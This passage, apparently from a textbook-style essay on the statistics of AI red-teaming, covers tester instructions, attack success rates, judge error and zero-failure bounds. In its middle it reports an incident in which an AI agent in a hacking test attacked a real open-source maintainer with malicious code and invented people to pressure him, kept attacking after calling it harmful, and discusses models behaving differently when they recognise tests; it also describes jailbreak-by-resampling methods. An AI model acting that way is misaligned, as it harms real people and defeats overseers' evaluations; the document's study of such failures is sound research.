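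Sharing the goals among five people reduces the error more than doubling the number of goals does, and it takes no more conversations than the original test. A company that used only one tester couldn't calculate any of these figures from its own data, because it couldn't estimate the 5 points.

### STAR's generated instructions

Weidinger and colleagues tried to control what testers did. For each conversation in STAR, a program generated instructions by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also named a demographic group. Testers still chose their own topics, but had to commit to one before starting.

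To see how well STAR covered the possible harms, the researchers compared it with Anthropic's exercise and a public one at the DEF CON hacking convention. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each and used software to sort them all by similarity into 20 clusters. The table combines some of those clusters.

| Share of conversations | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism, gender bias and demographic hate | 15% | 7% | 51% |
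| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% |
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal or financial data | 3% | 25% | under 1% |
| The exercise's three largest clusters | 52% | 43% | 56% |

The abstract of the STAR paper refers to "improved coverage", but the caption to the map calls the coverage similar to that of the other exercises. The counts support the caption, since STAR's conversations were about as concentrated as Anthropic's and more concentrated than DEF CON's. The instructions seem to have given the researchers control over where the conversations were concentrated, because STAR's testers focused on the harms they were asked about. Testers in the other exercises had more freedom but still clustered in areas that nobody had chosen as the main target.

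The comparison has serious limits, several of which Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. They used data from earlier exercises rather than running an experiment, so the testers and models varied along with the instructions. The map may also partly reflect the style of the models' replies. A better test would randomly assign testers to generated or open instructions and have them all probe the same model.

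The random instructions are more clearly useful within STAR. If testers choose their own targets, a high failure rate for one target may only mean that the best testers chose it. Random assignment largely removes that explanation. It let the researchers find that combinations of race and gender affected the chatbot's failures in ways they could not have predicted by adding the effects of each. The attacks also covered the groups fairly evenly, except for a few groups where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people.

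In the same study, about half of the attacks on a demographic group came from its members, and these testers did not succeed significantly more or less often than the others. Group membership made a clearer difference among raters than among testers.

### How the wording of instructions matters

Instructions can affect results even when the tester is a program. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

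They then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. One AI model used the 45 versions to attack five models, including itself, and a different model judged the 20,812 usable responses.

| Instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower kind | 16.1% |
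| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Includes examples | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Defines harm | 15.1% |
| No definition | 18.7% |

The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a stronger model as the tester. But they deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so the 7.3-point gap might be due to something else about the exercises that included examples. Specific wording raised the success rate for psychological harm but lowered it for the other two kinds of harm.

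Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical difference between models by 1.31. Their analysis covered three kinds of harm and five models, too few to estimate either figure precisely enough to support that ranking. Asking about a different harm also changes the question itself, not just its wording.

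They are right that a red team should publish its instructions. But they go too far in calling a success rate "uninterpretable" without those instructions, since wording effects of this size would be unlikely to explain a 50-point gap between two models. The experiment also had no human testers, who might ignore instructions that a program follows closely, or ask what the instructions mean.

### Has a second team ever repeated an exercise?

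It is hard to find published cases in which an independent team repeated an open-ended human exercise. The closest are three joint exercises that the international network of government AI safety institutes held between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviewed them and found no later ones.

These exercises were not designed as repeats. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which covers the July 2025 exercise, explains that the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test AI agents and that the results were secondary. They tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) likewise treats languages from Cantonese to Telugu one by one. If a model does worse in one language than in another, the difference may come from the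 language as well as from the testers. A real repeat would need two teams working in the same language.

Automated testers can repeat a test much more easily than humans can, but they vary too. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attacked the same vulnerable computer system 100 times, taking 98 different paths and fully succeeding in 56 runs. A company that replaces its human tester with a model still has to measure this variation, though it can do so at little expense.

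### Standard instructions and free exploration

Standard instructions make results easier to compare, because teams that look for the same harms in the same way have fewer reasons to differ. But the same instructions can also cause every team to miss the same thing. If they never mention code, ten teams may all report no failures involving code, and their agreement will look like good evidence of safety.

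Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 red-teaming practitioners, 20 of whom described the work as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts. One who had organised red-teaming competitions said of the results, "You can never say this is representative", because new kinds of attack keep appearing. Another had fixed 22 categories of risk before testing began, while a third sorted conversations into six types afterwards. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that categories fixed in advance may miss unexpected harms, whereas later sorting depends more on the researcher's judgment. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students who built or reused collections of prompts, and 19 of the 22 worked only with single messages, so their views are less informative about steering a long conversation.

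Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, compares two ways to use 50 hours of testing. Fifty testers could each spend an hour on many kinds of attack, or five experts could each spend ten hours on one kind. The first gives broader coverage, while the second finds the difficult failures that distinguish strong models. The chapter recommends unstructured testing for discovering new problems but says it is not enough for standardised measurement. It calls Anthropic's 2022 exercise structured, but Ganguli and colleagues describe their instructions as "fairly open-ended", so readers should check what testers were told rather than rely on the label.

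The case for free exploration depends on testers exploring, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Ganguli and colleagues didn't mention code in their instructions because they wanted to encourage creativity, and none of their testers tried it. Weidinger and colleagues also mapped conversations that real users had flagged as undesirable. About 30% of these fell in a cluster about advice and recommendations, which contained about 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of Anthropic's and DEF CON's. Users may flag a reply for being unhelpful as well as harmful, so red teams needn't match those proportions. Still, the gap suggests that telling testers to try anything doesn't lead them to the problems ordinary users run into.

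Standard instructions are better for comparing two models or tracking one over time, provided that several testers follow them, while free exploration is better for finding problems to add to the next set of instructions. Specialists may need free exploration most, since Weidinger and colleagues warn that detailed instructions can keep experts from using what they know, and suggest giving them the generated instructions only as a starting point. A company that uses both methods should report the results separately, because the failure rate from free exploration depends on what each tester chose to pursue.

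If two testers work independently on the same goals, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many failures they both missed. In the invented test, the second tester found 3 of the first tester's 12 failures, or a quarter. If he was equally likely to find any other failure, the 4 he found in all were about a quarter of the total, so there were about 16 failures. The two testers found 13 between them, which leaves about 3. That estimate is probably too low, because both testers will tend to find the easy failures, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

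## Which claims a red-team result can support

After two testers try the chatbot, the company has two failure rates, 15% and 5%, and transcripts of failures on 13 goals. It could use these results to show an engineer what to fix or to tell customers how often the chatbot fails. These claims need different evidence, so a company with strong evidence for one may have almost none for the other.

### From a transcript to a decision

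In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane treats validation as checking an argument. Test users write out the steps that lead from a performance to their conclusion, with the assumptions behind each step, then ask whether the argument is complete and the assumptions are plausible. Kane distinguishes four kinds of step: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The table applies them to the transcript in which the chatbot gave part of a method for reading someone's private messages.

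| Step | What the company concludes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the performance to a score | The reply deserves a 2, so it counts as a failure | The method doesn't work, or the rater misread the rubric |
| Generalization: from the score to the wider set of tasks | The chatbot fails on about 15% of goals like these | The 80 goals were unusually hard, or most testers would have found fewer failures |
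| Extrapolation: from the test to real use | Customers will get this kind of help from the chatbot | Few customers would persist for twenty messages, or the released version has a filter that the tested one lacked |
| Decision | The company should delay the release | The delay costs more than the harm it prevents, because a search engine gives the same method |

If one step fails, the conclusions before it can still hold. A chatbot that fails on 15% of goals in testing may fail far less often in public use, but 15% is still its failure rate on the test.

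*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who test with simulations, lists evidence that suits each step. Rater training supports scoring, while the sampling plan and agreement between raters support generalization. Extrapolation needs different evidence, such as a realistic setting. A red team with a very high reliability coefficient may therefore have no evidence about real use.

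### This failure can occur

The weakest claim is that the chatbot can give this kind of help, and for that one good transcript is enough. The company doesn't need a reliability coefficient, because it isn't generalizing to other goals or testers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticisms of attack success rates.

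That one transcript still has to be scored correctly. Someone who understands the method must check that it would work, and the company must know which version of the chatbot produced the transcript, under which settings. Sending the same messages again helps to rule out a logging fault or a doctored transcript. One repeat success is enough, however many attempts it takes. Failing to reproduce the reply is only weak evidence against the transcript, because a reply with a 1% chance of appearing would be missing from all of 50 reruns about 61% of the time.

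An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how much one such finding can matter. In July 2026 the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

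UK AISI concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and that it could not yet say how likely it was elsewhere. This conclusion fits the evidence. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the finding also applies only to that set-up, not to the model as the public uses it.

### It occurs at this rate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). If those runs were independent draws from some wider set, the 95% interval would be roughly 11% to 35%.

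The 43 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. The 21% is accurate for those 43 runs, but it doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would do the same in another hacking challenge, let alone in an office.

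Chouldechova and colleagues ask red teams to specify three things before they count successes: what makes an attack successful, which population of goals the tested goals represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets. The attack success rate then estimates the probability of success under those conditions. Many studies never state the success criterion, so nobody can tell what their rates estimate.

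A red team's goals can also be wrong for the test's purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's refusals. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about politics. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category and treated them as a sign that the models were vulnerable, but the models may have been answering harmless questions.

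The judge's mistakes change the rate too. Suppose that a model truly fails on a share α of goals. The judge flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the real failures, and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the acceptable replies. On average the red team will report:

attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

With α at 2%, a judge who is right 95% of the time in both cases produces a rate of 6.8%, which is the inflated figure that the careless rater reported in the discussion of Vermont. Solving the equation for α gives a correction:

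α = (attack success rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the chatbot's rater catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, a reported failure rate of 15% means a true rate of about 12%. But a reported rate of 5% could come from a chatbot that never failed. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the rater's true-positive and false-positive rates. When failures are rare, even a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can be larger than the true failure rate.

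Readers also need to know what the company counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from the published documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Out of 328 prompts, four led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Customers receive responses, so they would care about the rate per response, which nobody can calculate from the published figures.

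### Model A fails less than model B

Comparing two models doesn't require an exact rate for either, but both rates must estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual mistake, comparing rates that estimate different quantities, to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They found equivalent comparisons in well-cited work on jailbreaks.

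The developers of a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 89% on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, against 31% for an established method known as GCG. For GCG, they took one response to each request. For their own method, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, had a scoring model pick the most harmful of the 392, and counted the request as a success if the judge flagged that one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability:

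1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come entirely from the number of tries, which differed by a ratio of 392 to 1. The same effect occurs when one red-team tester persists for longer than another.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by having two Llama 2 models answer each of 100 requests 49 times under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

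An invented example shows how both can be true. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% however many times each is tried. If every request has a 20% chance, a single try still succeeds 20% of the time, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries. Higher temperatures moved the models towards the second pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore suggests reporting how the chance of success varies from prompt to prompt, so that readers can calculate the rate for any number of tries.

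Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88%. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and some of the requests were the harmless ones about dating and politics. But they are close enough that anyone who claims a new jailbreak works should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

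Giving two models the same number of tries is not enough for a fair comparison if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In one example, both models fail on half of the goals, and the judge assesses 80% of each model's replies correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 76% | 90% |
| Acceptable replies that the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
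| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much worse only because the judge is quicker to flag its replies. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Chouldechova and colleagues cite, found a real example of this. Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of giving a safe answer, which their judges often mistook for harm, and such mistakes were rare with other models. A company that checks its judge against human labels should therefore check it separately for each model, because one overall accuracy figure would have hidden the problem in the table.

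Chouldechova and colleagues present comparable quantities and valid measurement as sufficient conditions for a meaningful comparison. A comparison that falls slightly short of these conditions may still rank the models correctly. Suppose model A's measured failure rate is 5% and model B's is 60%, and the company is confident that on both models its judge catches at least 70% of real failures and wrongly flags at most 30% of acceptable replies. By the correction formula, A's true rate is at most about 7% and B's is at least about 43%, so no errors within those limits would reverse the ranking. Most published comparisons between competing models involve much smaller gaps, and the criticism holds for those.

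Sampling error makes small gaps even harder to detect. Kaur calculates that a red team would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the chance is about 23%. Finding no difference is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally safe.

Even a valid comparison may leave out something the company cares about. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model that refuses to discuss any sensitive subject will do well on a test that only counts harmful replies. That model would not help the parent who is worried about a child's messages, so a fair comparison also needs some harmless requests that a good model should answer.

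### No failures in 520 prompts

The hardest claim to support is that a failure is absent, because testers can only report that they didn't find it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) word such a result carefully in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and report "no confirmed instances".

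A clean result does put a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. For the chatbot's 80 goals, the limit would be 3.7%, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 27.

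Whether 0.57% is reassuring depends on the harm. It may be good enough for rude jokes, but a company worried about help with biological weapons wants to rule out far smaller rates. Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about those. The measure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the failure rate is unacceptably high, divided by its probability if the rate is acceptable:

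likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. In Kaur's main example, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The table applies the formula to 520 clean prompts, and its last column is for someone who initially thought the two rates were equally likely.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result |
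|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean result is strong evidence against fairly common harm but weak evidence against rare harm, because a model that rarely fails is also likely to produce a clean result. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would get through all 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time.

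Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against people who think them worthless, and points out that at a 1% rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. That is true, but both results favour the lower rate, because at a 1% rate the red team should have expected about five failures in 520 prompts. One failure in 520 can therefore prove that a failure is possible and also be evidence that failures are uncommon.

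Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. A test is more informative the more its results differ between acceptable and unsafe models. Suppose an expert team, given a week, would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the model being tested, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which lowers a 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at the 0.1% rate. But if the same team would also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67, so a high attack success rate doesn't show that a red team can tell acceptable models from unsafe ones.

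These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate the 90%, the company would have to give its testers a model known to have the weakness and see how often they find it. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often testers find the weakness. Estimating the 10% is even harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable.

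A clean result also depends on where people looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained access to real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic then found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is much better evidence that there were no others, but the first would have looked just as thorough to someone outside the company.

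### When the prompts are not independent

The formula for zero failures treats every prompt as an independent trial. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt from a template will probably refuse the others.

Survey researchers handle this with a design effect, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between responses within a group:

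effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation is only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur warns that this calculation is a rough guide when failures are rare, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates.

The table applies that model to 520 clean prompts built from 20 templates of 26 prompts each.

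| Correlation within a template | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (all prompts independent) | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 (each template always succeeds or always fails) | 13.9% |

In the last row, the red team has effectively run 20 trials. Correlation also weakens the likelihood ratio. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a correlation of 0.1 moves the ratio from 0.77 to 0.88, making already poor evidence worse. Kaur doesn't estimate the correlation in AdvBench or any other benchmark, so the true limit for a clean run on one of them is unknown, though it can't be lower than 0.57%.

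Free probing is an extreme case, because a tester who sends a hundred messages, each depending on the last reply, has made only one attempt. A second independent trial requires a new tester who starts again from the beginning.

### From the test to real use

These limits apply only to the set of prompts that the red team sampled. A chatbot could refuse all 520 requests in English and comply with the same requests in Welsh. To infer from a clean result that the chatbot will be as safe with the public, the company has to assume that the test prompts resemble what people will send.

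Kaur compared two benchmarks of attacks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average textual similarity of 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, and attacks should differ from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

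UK AISI started from a failure that had already happened in the real world, and wanted to know what had caused it and how far it extended. In its reasoning during the July incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have honestly mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out.

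Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working memory with a summary of what they have done. The researchers took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from this edited summary, while another AI system generated fake responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

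After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An honest mistake therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. It often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Their explanation relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what drives its behaviour.

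The gap between what a model says and what it does matters to red teams whatever its cause, because answers to questions are a weak basis for predicting conduct on a long task. A company could ask its chatbot whether it would help someone read another person's messages, and get a reassuring no. In the replay, six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The gap depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

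The replay started from one transcript, at a point where the model had already committed to the attack. To see whether the behaviour extended beyond that case, the researchers generated 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
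| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The incident was clearly not a freak event, but the lower rows need more careful interpretation. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs, so it had fewer chances to attack and its 8% is probably too low. Opus 5.5's result was zero in 300 runs, which would give an upper limit of 1% if the runs were independent. But they were three attempts at each of 100 challenges, and if all three attempts at a challenge always had the same result, the limit would be 3%.

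The two zeros at the bottom also mean different things. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's was mainly that it had met, or expected to meet, practical obstacles, so its zero gives little assurance to a company that plans to use it where an attack would be easier.

### Models that recognise a test

Most pupils try harder when they know they are sitting an examination. An AI model that detects a test may likewise behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes a safety result hard to extrapolate to that use.

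Järviniemi and colleagues separate a model's recognition of a simulation from its recognition of a test, because the two bias the result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, since it believes nobody can get hurt, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may hold back.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate what it would do on a real network, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task. A model may also suspect that its conduct is being tested, but Mythos 5's reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often, and they were also the ones that hardly ever attacked.

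The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which. The comparison is sound for these 100 challenges, but the claim that Anthropic's newer models would attack less in real use has much weaker support.

Models may be recognizing tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, which come from examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. Anthropic's judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how the choices changed, or by how much, so readers don't know how far to discount the results.

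Comparing transcripts with and without signs of recognition would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't settle the question. The most artificial scenarios are probably both the easiest to recognise and the ones with the strongest incentives to misbehave, so the two sets of transcripts would differ in more than recognition. A better experiment would vary only how realistic the same scenario looks.

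Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Their best argument is the incident in which the model described real people as simulated. OpenAI has also found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. The recommendation is sensible for showing that a failure can occur. It doesn't make a measured failure rate reliable, because a model that correctly recognises a simulation may fail more often there than elsewhere.

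### From a result to a decision

UK AISI acted on the July incident within an hour by stopping the tests, and later decided that its evaluators must justify internet access each time they grant it. It didn't need to know how often the behaviour occurs to make either decision. Stopping a test does little harm compared with an attack on a real person, so proof that the behaviour could occur was enough. The company with the chatbot is in the same position when it decides whether to fix the private-messages failure.

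A decision to release a model relies on absence, or at least on rarity, and the evidence it needs depends on the costs of being wrong. Kaur gives a rule for the largest likelihood ratio that would justify a release:

required likelihood ratio = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds)

The cost ratio is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily, and the prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. If the company thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, it needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. It would then need 915 clean prompts to choose between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 9,204 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%.

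An automated system could easily send 92,097 prompts, but writing that many independent ones is harder. If most of them are rewordings of a few hundred requests, the company has far less evidence than 92,097 independent prompts would provide. For harms that rare, it would have to base its decision on something other than a red-team test that found no failures, such as a separately tested filter or limits on who can use the model.

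## Language models as additional raters

The company with the chatbot would need 9,204 prompts without a failure to choose between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Judging every reply, at two minutes each, would take a person about 300 hours. Many evaluators now give this job to a language model, which reads each transcript alongside a rubric and returns a score.

The main attraction of model judges is their low cost. *LLM Judges as Raters*, by Sunkavalli (2026), made 110,571 calls to model judges, most of them to score essays, for about $460, or 0.4 cents each. Model judges also make very large evaluations practical. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), used one to score 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated teenagers and adults. Experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched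 the judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of .667.

Evaluators still need the experts because an open-ended probe has no answer key. For example, whether a story about prejudice breaks a rule against promoting hatred depends on what people mean by the rule. A language model's ratings show only how that model responds to that rubric until someone compares them with human ratings.

### When a model could replace a person

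A model judge is interchangeable with a human rater if replacing one rater with the model would change the scores no more than replacing that rater with another qualified person would. The model has to be about as severe as the human raters on the panel and rank the work much as they do. A basic check is to compare the model's agreement with each human rater to the agreement between two human raters on the same work.

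Some language model judges agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators and a language model judge independently scored 100 pairs of outputs. The annotators' kappa with each other was .619, and the judge's kappas with each of them were .693, .596 and .700. But agreement with the judge was low on two criteria, so the researchers didn't rely on its numerical scores for those.

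*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested whether models could replace one or two human raters of student writing without changing the level of agreement. The paper points out that a model that scored more accurately than the people would lower the agreement and so appear to fail this check. Matching human raters is also a low standard when they disagree with each other, and their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on only 5 of the study's 31 economics criteria.

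A judge can also pass while making a consistent mistake, as Kishore's simulated models did despite their built-in preference for long answers.

The result also depends on which people the evaluator chooses. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlations were .43 to .61 with three experts but only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they weren't scoring at random. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. A company that reports "agreement with humans" therefore needs to specify which group of people it used for the comparison.

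### Agreement with a consensus

Researchers often measure how often a language model judge agrees with the majority verdict of several people, then compare that rate with the agreement between two individuals. This comparison favors the model, because a majority vote cancels some of the individuals' mistakes and is easier to agree with.

Suppose three raters each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, both answers are equally common, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time, for a kappa of .36. Their majority verdict will be right 90% of the time. A fourth rater who is no better than the others will agree with that majority 74% of the time, for a kappa of about .48. A model with a kappa of .48 against the consensus would therefore be only as good as one more person, even though its kappa is higher than the .36 between two individual raters.

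*RouterWorld* (2026) compares its judge's agreement with six experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority verdict was .835, the same as the experts' Fleiss's kappa, so the paper concludes that the judge "operates at human-level reliability". But the judge matched the majority 92% of the time, slightly less often than pairs of experts matched each other (95%), even though a majority verdict is easier to match than a single expert's.

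The problem doesn't always reverse the conclusion. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), annotators of mathematics tutoring dialogues had average pairwise kappas of .51 on clear cases and .55 on borderline ones. Against the annotators' consensus, four model judges scored .79 to .91 on clear cases and .74 to .87 on borderline ones. Under the same assumptions as in the invented example, one more annotator of equal skill would have scored about .63 on clear cases and .67 on borderline ones. The judges still score higher, but by less than the published figures suggest.

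People can agree with a language model judge more than with each other, as the figures for two of the three annotators in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* suggest. We would expect this if the annotators made many random mistakes and the judge made few, but it could also happen if the judge shared some of each annotator's mistakes. When annotators agree very little, their ratings are a weak check on any judge, and it is better to find out why they disagree.

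### Examination essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and model raters on a Chinese-language examination. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners and seven models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 pieces from 0 to 6.

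With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for human raters and .71 for language models. The gap was wider for single scores.

| Coefficient for one score from one rater | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, same task but another rater | .75 | .54 |
| Stories, another task and another rater | .57 | .39 |
| Emails, same task but another rater | .85 | .65 |
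| Emails, another task and another rater | .54 | .29 |

Agreement about one piece of work overstated how well a score would generalize to another task, as it had in California's science test. The models differed less in severity than the two examiners did, but disagreed more about which students had written better.

The .71 is for two models drawn from a mixed group of seven, some of which were weak even in 2025, so two good current models might do better. The estimates also come from only 30 students and two examiners. The study is more useful for its method than for measuring today's judges.

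### Severity, halo and new versions

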